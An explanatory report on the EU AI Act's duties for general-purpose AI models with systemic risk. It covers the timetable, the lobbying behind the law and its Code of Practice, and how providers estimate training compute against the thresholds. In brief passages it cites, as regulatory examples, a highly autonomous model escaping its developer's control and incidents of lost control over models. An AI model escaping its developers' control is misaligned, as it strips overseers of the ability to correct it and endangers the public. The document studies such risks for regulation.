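# EU rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

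## What the rules require, of whom and since when

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models form one chapter of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. They place duties on companies that supply models able to do many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Companies whose models are among the most capable in the world, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", have heavier duties. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

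### Why models have rules of their own

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for them. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are the second level and must meet detailed requirements before companies may sell them. The two lowest levels carry light duties or none.

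This scheme depends on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no specific purpose. The same language model can sort job applications in one product and write birthday cards in another. The Act therefore contains a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. These duties apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

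Part of the reason is that companies building on somebody else's model need information from its developer. A company that builds a recruitment tool this way has to meet the high-risk requirements, but it cannot easily find out for itself what went into the model or where it fails. The other part is that some dangers come from the model itself rather than from any one product. The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and a highly autonomous model that escapes its developer's control. A regulator that checked products one at a time would keep finding the same flaw, each time at a company poorly placed to fix it.

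The line between model and system is less clear in practice. The Commission lists as an open question which safety measures belong at the model level and which at the system level. A company that puts its own model into its own product has to follow both sets of rules.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface, search tools or filters. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can build it into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

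Suppose that company A, in California, trains a language model and lets customers in the EU send text to it over the internet. Company A is the provider, because it developed the model and supplies it under its own name. It placed the model on the market on the day it first made the model available in the EU in the course of business. The same would be true if it offered the model for free or as a download. The rules apply to company A even though it is in California, because it placed the model on the EU market.

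Company B, in Milan, then builds a recruitment tool on the model, which makes it a downstream provider. It is responsible for the tool, while company A is responsible for the model. If company A also launches its own chatbot, it is responsible for both the model and the chatbot. If it had launched the chatbot first, that launch would normally have counted as placing the underlying model on the market too.

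Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to make a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps such as multiplying two numbers, and is a total rather than a speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use it because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A model twice as large, trained on twice as much data, takes about four times the compute. Compute therefore reflects both size and data in one number, which a provider can estimate before training starts. The Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but the main thresholds are based on it, including the 10^25 FLOP above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk.

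These guidelines do not bind providers, but they matter in practice because they set out how the Commission reads the Act and intends to enforce it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, so a provider that disagrees with the Commission's reading could win in court.

### Two tiers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in the first part of the table, and providers of models with systemic risk also have the rest.

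| Applies to | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Every general-purpose AI model | Keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request | 53 |
| | Give downstream providers the information they need to use the model and meet their own duties | 53 |
| | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 |
| | Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53 |
| | If based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it | 54 |
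| Models with systemic risk, in addition | Notify the Commission, at the latest two weeks after it is clear that the model will meet the threshold | 52 |
| | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | 55 |
| | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 55 |
| | Track serious incidents and report them | 55 |
| | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | 55 |

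The first tier mostly requires disclosure. A provider could meet nearly all of it without changing how its model behaves, though the copyright policy affects how the provider gathers data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the training summary is the only item a provider must publish, and the technical documentation stays with the provider until an authority asks for it. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

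The second tier requires a provider to find out what its model could do wrong and act on what it finds. Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk, in summary, as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also be one that could seriously affect the EU, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how far a provider must reduce a risk. Much of the practical detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that most of the relevant providers have signed.

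The European Commission expects providers that intend to sell a model with systemic risk in the EU to assess and reduce those risks continuously, from the start of the main training run until the model goes out of use. This is in some tension with Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission treats that exemption as a general rule with exceptions. The duty to notify can arise before training has finished, and Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development.

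### Who supervises

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, does most of the supervisory work. It monitors providers, receives their notifications and incident reports, and prepares enforcement. Under Article 3, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore makes any decision to impose a fine, even if AI Office staff prepared the whole case.

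The Commission has exclusive competence over the model rules, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates, so a provider does not have to deal with 27 national regulators over the same model. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and when they need information about a model to do so, they can ask the AI Office to obtain it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

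Member states take part in this work through the AI Board. The Commission showed the Board an early version of the guidelines. The Board and the AI Office both assess whether a code of practice adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but the Board does not investigate providers.

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to evaluate models and on which models have systemic risk. They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss model monitoring, incidents in which developers lost control of models, and recursive self-improvement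 (AI helping to build better AI).

The Advisory Forum has a wider remit but less technical authority. Its members come from industry, civil society and academia, and advise on the whole Act, including technical standards. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity are permanent members.

The Commission did not announce the members of the panel and the forum until 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply and two months before enforcement was due to start (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). For most of the first year, the panel had no members to raise an alert, so the Commission would have had to make any designation on its own initiative.

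### The timetable

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists three dates for the model rules. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market after that date. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

In the year between the first two dates, the Commission could not investigate or fine anybody for breaching the duties, but they were still legally binding, as the guidelines explicitly state. The AI Office spent the year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff go through a provider's risk assessments with the provider and press for improvements. These dialogues remain its preferred tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act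 obligations*. Since August 2026, if these dialogues fail, the AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and seek a fine.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. As a result, company A must already give company B the information that B needs to meet its duties for a high-risk recruitment tool, although most of those duties will not bind B for another year.

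The transition for older models can be hard to apply because a provider first has to know what counts as one model. The Commission considers that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. It treats anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after launch, as part of the same model.

Suppose company A pre-trained a model in 2024 and launched it in the EU in March 2025. In March 2026 it trained the model further and released a better version under a new name. In the Commission's view, this is still the model that company A placed on the market in March 2025, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the rules. Even then, company A will not have to retrain the model or make it "unlearn" material where it cannot undo what it did in the past, where information about the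 training data no longer exists, or where finding that information would be a disproportionate burden. It will have to disclose and justify each such gap in its copyright policy and its training summary.

Now suppose that company A began a fresh pre-training run in May 2025, planned to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and launched the resulting model in the EU in October 2025. This model gets no transition period. It was still in training on 2 August 2025, but the company already knew that the model would pass the threshold and planned to sell it in the EU. Under the guidelines, the company was expected to notify the Commission within two weeks, by 16 August. From the October launch, it owed every duty in the table that applies to it, including appointing a representative in the EU. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could only have raised a failure to meet these duties in a dialogue with the company.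 Since then, it has been able to fine the company.

In December 2026, company A can therefore be selling two models, one fully subject to enforcement and the other with eight months left before it is. The difference depends on the age of the pre-training run and the date of the first launch, not the date of the latest release. This gives providers some reason to keep improving an old model until August 2027 instead of training a new one. It is hard for outsiders to tell how many do, because a release's name and date do not show which pre-training run it is based on.

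## How the law and the Code of Practice were negotiated

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and included no rules for models. Before a proposal can become law, the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on one text. The AI Act trilogues ran from June to December 2023 and nearly failed over the rules for models.

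Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025, while companies, campaigners and governments argued again over many of the same points.

### Four proposals and a deal

The main dispute was whether to regulate the models themselves or only the products that companies build on them. The table compares the four main proposals with the final deal.

| Text | What it covered | What companies would have to do |
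|---|---|---|
| Council position, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could become part of a high-risk product | Meet high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would decide later |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | All "foundation models" | Show what risks they could foresee; for models that generate content, also disclose that AI made it and summarise copyrighted training data |
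| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Uses of AI, with foundation models left to a code of conduct | Publish information sheets on their models, with penalties only after repeated breaches |
| Council presidency compromise, 28 November 2023 | All general-purpose models, with a higher tier above 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users in the EU | Evaluate and document every model; in the higher tier, also assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents and secure the model |
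| Final deal, December 2023 | All general-purpose models, with a higher tier above 10^25 FLOP | Document every model; in the higher tier, also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents and secure the model |

The Council adopted its position within days of ChatGPT's release. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Council left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, through an implementing act (a piece of secondary legislation) that would follow a detailed impact assessment. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected even to this, arguing that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based logic.

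In March 2023, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any system that could write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would label many activities high-risk that were not risky at all. By June, Parliament had settled on a separate article, 28b, for foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, 2023). These models would not count as high-risk by default, so their developers would avoid the Act's heaviest requirements (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023).

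Article 28b was still the most demanding of the proposals in scope. It applied to foundation models of every size and required developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment as well as to health and safety.

### What the US companies asked for

Most public information about the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group is partisan, but much of its evidence consists of official meeting registers and documents it obtained through freedom of information requests.

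Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings about AI that members of Parliament had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. Senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A later article (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024) put the corporate share of the Commission's high-level meetings for the whole year at 78%. Companies had far more access than anybody else, but these counts don't measure how much difference the meetings made.

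The position papers are more informative. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that the law should address the risk of applications rather than the technology, and OpenAI had made the same argument before it launched ChatGPT. Once Parliament had voted for Article 28b, the companies' requests became more specific. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when somebody used them for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' versions side by side and put its own preferred wording in the fourth column, where the agreed text would normally go.

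The US government also suggested edits in a paper in August 2023. It asked, among other things, that the experts who checked foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

By October, negotiators were discussing a top tier of "very capable" models, which outside auditors would vet regularly. This became public on 17 October, but a Microsoft paper dated 13 October had already argued that the rules should cover only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, which is plausible given the dates. Google instead asked the negotiators to reject the new tier.

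### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

The talks deadlocked on 10 November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI systems rather than in the technology itself. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, with a European body to draw up guidelines. They called this "mandatory self-regulation", though companies would face no sanctions at first.

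One of their concerns was competition. An earlier idea was to make the code binding only on the largest providers, most of them American. The Decoder reports that the three governments feared customers would then trust smaller European providers less, so they wanted the code to cover companies of every size.

Two start-ups had a strong interest in this outcome and unusually good access to the governments concerned. The French developer Mistral had 22 employees. It was founded in spring 2023, and its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months later. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. He had called for more regulation while in office, but now wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies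 warned of disproportionate compliance costs. French senators criticised what they saw as a conflict of interest.

Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained lobbying papers in which the company argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government later adopted that argument.

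The documents and dates make it likely that the two companies influenced their governments. How much is harder to say, because France and Germany also wanted a domestic AI industry, as their ministers said openly. The suspicion that Mistral was acting for Microsoft has less support. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi then asked whether the partnership had been in preparation during the negotiations, because people involved had noticed that the big US companies lobbied less towards the end. Green members of Parliament put the question to the Commission. The timing is suggestive, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no other evidence for this suspicion.

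### What each side got

The Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union tried to rescue the talks with a compromise, set out in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency told the other governments that its text contained "only very limited obligations" for models and that companies could show compliance through codes of practice. It also asked whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The Act now includes that exemption.

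Negotiators reached the final deal in December after about 36 hours of talks. They cut the compute threshold to a tenth of the level in the presidency's text and added adversarial testing for the higher tier. They also dropped the requirement that providers of ordinary models evaluate them, possibly in exchange.

Parliament got binding duties for models in the law itself, with a regulator to enforce them. It had to give up the risk duties for models below the threshold, along with the fundamental rights checks it had wanted for all foundation models. The three governments failed to keep models out of the legislation, but codes became the main way to comply, and companies the size of Mistral at the time mostly faced paperwork. Both start-ups said they could accept the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

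The outcome was mixed for the US companies. Article 55 doesn't require independent auditors, and only the most capable models carry risk duties, which is close to what Microsoft had asked for in October. But every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, which the companies had fought hard against disclosing. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the Act as the product of a successful capture of policymaking. That description fits the lower tier of rules better than the higher one. The group noted in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold, but a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow.

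### How the experts wrote the Code

The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The AI Office organised the work but appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs to do the drafting. It selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the matter. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safety measures, and governance. The best-known experts were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament.

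According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code, including model developers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. Participants had two to four weeks to comment on each draft, and sent 354 responses to the first and 336 to the second.

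Much of the text changed between drafts, and the chairs explained some of the changes. The first draft, for example, required a provider's report to the AI Office to match the documents the provider used for its own decisions about a model. Respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any internal research into systemic risks before it began. The chairs accepted this and asked only for the reasoning behind each decision. Changes to the list of risks, the measurable targets and the role of outside evaluators attracted more attention because they affected how much the Code would require.

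### Why discrimination left the list of risks

The Code had to tell providers which systemic risks to look for. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs listed six:

- offensive use of AI in cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
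- large-scale illegal discrimination

Providers could add further risks, such as mass surveillance, but did not have to.

Some participants thought the list already favoured the wrong risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that it put theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood ahead of harms to fundamental rights for which there was evidence (CDT 2024). Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, similarly argued in *EU AI Act* that effort spent on the speculative categories would leave providers with fewer resources for risks backed by more recent evidence.

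The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved further in the direction critics disliked. It kept discrimination among the main risks, with a note that this did not include intentional misuse. But the chairs put privacy, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and most other threats to fundamental rights in a new, weaker category called "additional risks for consideration". Providers had to consider these when deciding whether their model had any further systemic risks.

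Google and Microsoft both argued in confidential papers to member states that discrimination belonged in the new category of optional risks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that the two companies' papers made this argument in identical words. The chairs made the change in the third draft. A provider would have to look into discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

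This is the clearest case in the drafting of companies getting something they had asked for. It is weaker evidence that they got it because they asked, since the chairs had their own argument for it. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the chairs told critics that developers cannot know every way others will use a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications should answer for those that violate human rights. The chairs also kept a clause under which a gap in the Code does not free a provider from its legal responsibility to assess systemic risks.

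Civil society groups rejected the argument about applications. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) pointed out that the Act requires model providers to deal with systemic risks whether or not others further down the chain have a similar duty. It also cited a list of model hazards from a consortium of engineers as proof that developers can identify such risks in practice. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, and that its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, mention discrimination and privacy. Eight current and former members of Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

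Much of the disagreement stems from the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small and old models discriminate too, so it is hard to argue that discrimination in general is specific to advanced ones. But a bias in one model can reach thousands of products, and the model's provider may be the only company able to remove it. The critics therefore had a good case that discrimination could be a systemic risk, but a weaker case that it always is.

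The final Code compromises on discrimination. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every signatory must assess, which now has four entries. However, signatories must also consider a broad set of factors and list other risks from their model that could be systemic. Whether discrimination gets any attention therefore depends on how seriously each provider does this, and on whether the AI Office objects when a provider does not take it seriously.

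### Targets and outside evaluators

The chairs originally planned to attach key performance indicators to the Code's measures. These measurable targets would let the AI Office check whether a provider had done what it promised. The first draft included the plan but few examples, while the second had many, mostly percentages. For example, a provider would have to define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks it had identified, and either describe safeguards for 100% of its risk levels or admit that none existed yet.

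In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the indicators, told readers not to expect them back, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The Code lost a simple way to compare companies, but perhaps not much more, because a provider could have met most of the sample targets by filling in every section of a document, however poor the contents. For example, a company could have met the target of 100% for "risks with a defined unacceptable level" regardless of where it set the level.

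Negotiators had already disagreed over outside evaluation in the trilogues, and Article 55 does not specify who should test a model. In the first draft of the Code, the chairs asked for qualified third parties to validate important test results, above all for the most severe risks, and for outsiders to probe models without a fixed plan. In the second draft, they asked providers to explain how outside assessments had informed the decision to release a model, and to give the assessors' reports to the AI Office.

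The third draft would have committed providers to obtaining independent external assessments before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, unless the model qualified as "sufficiently safe". After launch, providers would have helped outside researchers examine it further. The chairs were weakening the list of risks, but they kept a requirement that Microsoft had tried to remove from the law in 2023. The final Code also provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions.

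One participant from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation, but far less fiercely than they had resisted the copyright measures. Rightsholders thought the third draft conceded too much on copyright.

### Who had access to the drafters

Companies that develop models could attend workshops with the chairs that were closed to everybody else. The European Commission explained publicly in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that these companies had this access because they were the main addressees of the Code. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were from the US.

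The other participants, some 350 organisations, had a much more limited role. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that they could not unmute themselves or write comments in meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered only the ten most popular. According to the same sources, the organisers had promised to share the minutes of the company workshops but did not. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they learned that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process.

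In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Google was right about the number of participants, but it overlooked that developers had much closer contact with the people writing the text.

The investigation also raised questions about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft had given the lead firm, Wavestone, a partner award in 2024, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying corporate members of CEPS, a think tank in the same consortium. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic point of view. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. This is a smaller role than drafting, but a person who summarises hundreds of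 comments has some influence over which ones the drafters notice.

The most serious complaint concerned the last months, after the third draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati works at The Future Society, a policy organisation, so both were well placed to hear of such things, but they gave no documents or names in support. In July, five members of Parliament from four political groups similarly alleged that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. The unequal workshops are beyond dispute, but the claim that companies saw the final text early rests on two second-hand accounts.

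The companies had influence partly because the Code is voluntary. The Commission wanted the large developers to sign, and they could threaten not to, as Meta did well before the text was final. One civil society participant said that without their signatures the Code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its position. Providers have to comply with the Act whether they sign or not, and the Commission can give a code general validity across the EU without anybody's signature.

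### The late final text and the call to "stop the clock"

Outside pressure grew in the spring of 2025. Meta had described the second draft as "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pressing for a pause in implementing the Act. The deadline of 2 May passed without a final text.

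Early in July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules, and wanted the pause to cover the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Their case was stronger because the Code had still not been published. The model duties were due to start within a month, and providers did not know how the Code would recommend meeting them.

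The Commission published the final Code on 10 July and refused to delay. Andrews collected the first reactions in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, acknowledged that the safety chapter was leaner than before but still found the Code too prescriptive and said companies needed more time. The five members of Parliament, by contrast, accused the Commission of allowing provisions on public transparency to be cut at the last minute and those on assessing and reducing risks to be weakened.

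Benifei signed that letter, but he also said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft. In his view, the providers had won so many concessions that they had no excuse for not honouring the Code.

The companies behind the open letter had asked for both the model duties and the high-risk rules to be postponed. The model duties began on schedule, but the AI Omnibus later postponed the high-risk rules. The Omnibus was part of a wider package of proposals, much of which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) attribute to lobbying by large technology companies, with support from the Trump administration.

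## Deciding whether a model is general-purpose and who its provider is

The duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model, so a company must determine whether its model is general-purpose and, if so, whether the company is the provider. The Act is vague on both points, and most of the practical tests come from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

### The definition and the 10^23 criterion

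Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into a variety of products. The way the provider releases the model does not matter. The article also mentions self-supervision as a typical training method but does not require it. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text.

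The Act does not specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a model must perform them. Under recital 98, however, a model counts as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model.

The European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Language includes speech and computer code. The Commission chose this measure because it judged that it could not write a precise list of tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform. It puts language first because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater degree than any other type of output allows.

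Developers use roughly 10^23 floating-point operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data, so the threshold expresses recital 98 as a single number. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that the smallest models it had used as reference points were research projects by academics and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover. It can revise the criterion as the technology changes, but the threshold was still 10^23 at the end of July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

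### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a provider can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The formula multiplies by 6 because a model performs about two operations per parameter when it processes a token, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The formula works for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. It would overestimate the computation for a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token.

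Suppose a company trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, so the model is probably not general-purpose. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the training compute is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times the threshold. If that model generates text, the company should assume the rules apply.

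The number of training tokens includes repeats. One of the Commission's reference models was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion training tokens.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds, to train. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold.

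The provider may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%, and it must record its assumptions. The European Commission's AI Act service desk expects providers to make the estimate before starting a large pre-training run.

Under the guidelines, a provider checking a model against the 10^23 criterion counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, the provider counts nearly all compute that makes the model more capable.

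| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^23 | Counts towards 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data made by a model), including samples later thrown away | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns | No | No |
| Training separate models that score the model's answers | No | No |
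| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No | No |

The difference between the two columns can be very large. Suppose a company uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best trillion, and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 criterion. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and all of it counts towards the 10^25 threshold, including the compute used to generate the 9 trillion tokens the company discarded.

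The Commission is inconsistent about this. Its service desk states both thresholds in cumulative compute, the broader measure, which would put the small model about 80 times over the lower threshold. The guidelines are more formal and define the term explicitly, so a provider has good grounds for following them, but it would be wise to ask the AI Office before relying on the lower figure.

### Narrow models, and general models that produce something else

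*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the criterion as a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a provider can overturn it with evidence. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. The model produces text and its training compute is ten times the threshold, but if transcription is all it does well, it is not general-purpose. The Commission takes the same view of models that only sharpen images or only turn lyrics into songs.

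The European Commission noted in an earlier set of answers that a model can be general-purpose even if its developer tuned it to be particularly good at one task or in one field. For example, a chatbot that a company has adapted for legal work would normally remain general-purpose, because it can usually still do unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe.

Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, or one that produces neither language nor pictures, is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this to ESM3, a protein design model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The paper argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 as having systemic risk because its capabilities in its field are state of the art.

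The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. Whether ESM3 qualifies depends on whether different jobs in protein design count as distinct tasks. The Commission's examples suggest that they do not, since it treats modelling weather or physical systems as a narrow set of tasks. If it took the same view of proteins, the rules for general-purpose models would not apply to a specialised biological model, however dangerous it was.

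### Commissioned models and models inside products

A company can be a model's provider without training the model itself. If company A pays a contractor to develop a model and then releases it under its own name, company A is the provider. If two companies share the work, the Commission considers under whose authority the training took place, looking at their contracts among other things. When a consortium has a model developed, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself is. A website that hosts a model for download is not its provider, nor is an employer that buys licences for its staff.

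A company that never sells its model separately can still be a provider, because launching its own app in the EU also places the model inside the app on the market. When a model is part of another company's product, who is responsible for the model can also depend on where its developer first supplied it. If a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, but another company puts the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider.

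Internal use is harder to judge. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own model and used it only in-house to decide on loans would therefore be a provider. The service desk says internal use counts "at least" in these cases, so other internal uses may also count. It is unclear, for example, whether a frontier developer places an unreleased model on the market by using it to write code for its products. The Commission has not explained what makes a process essential.

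### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

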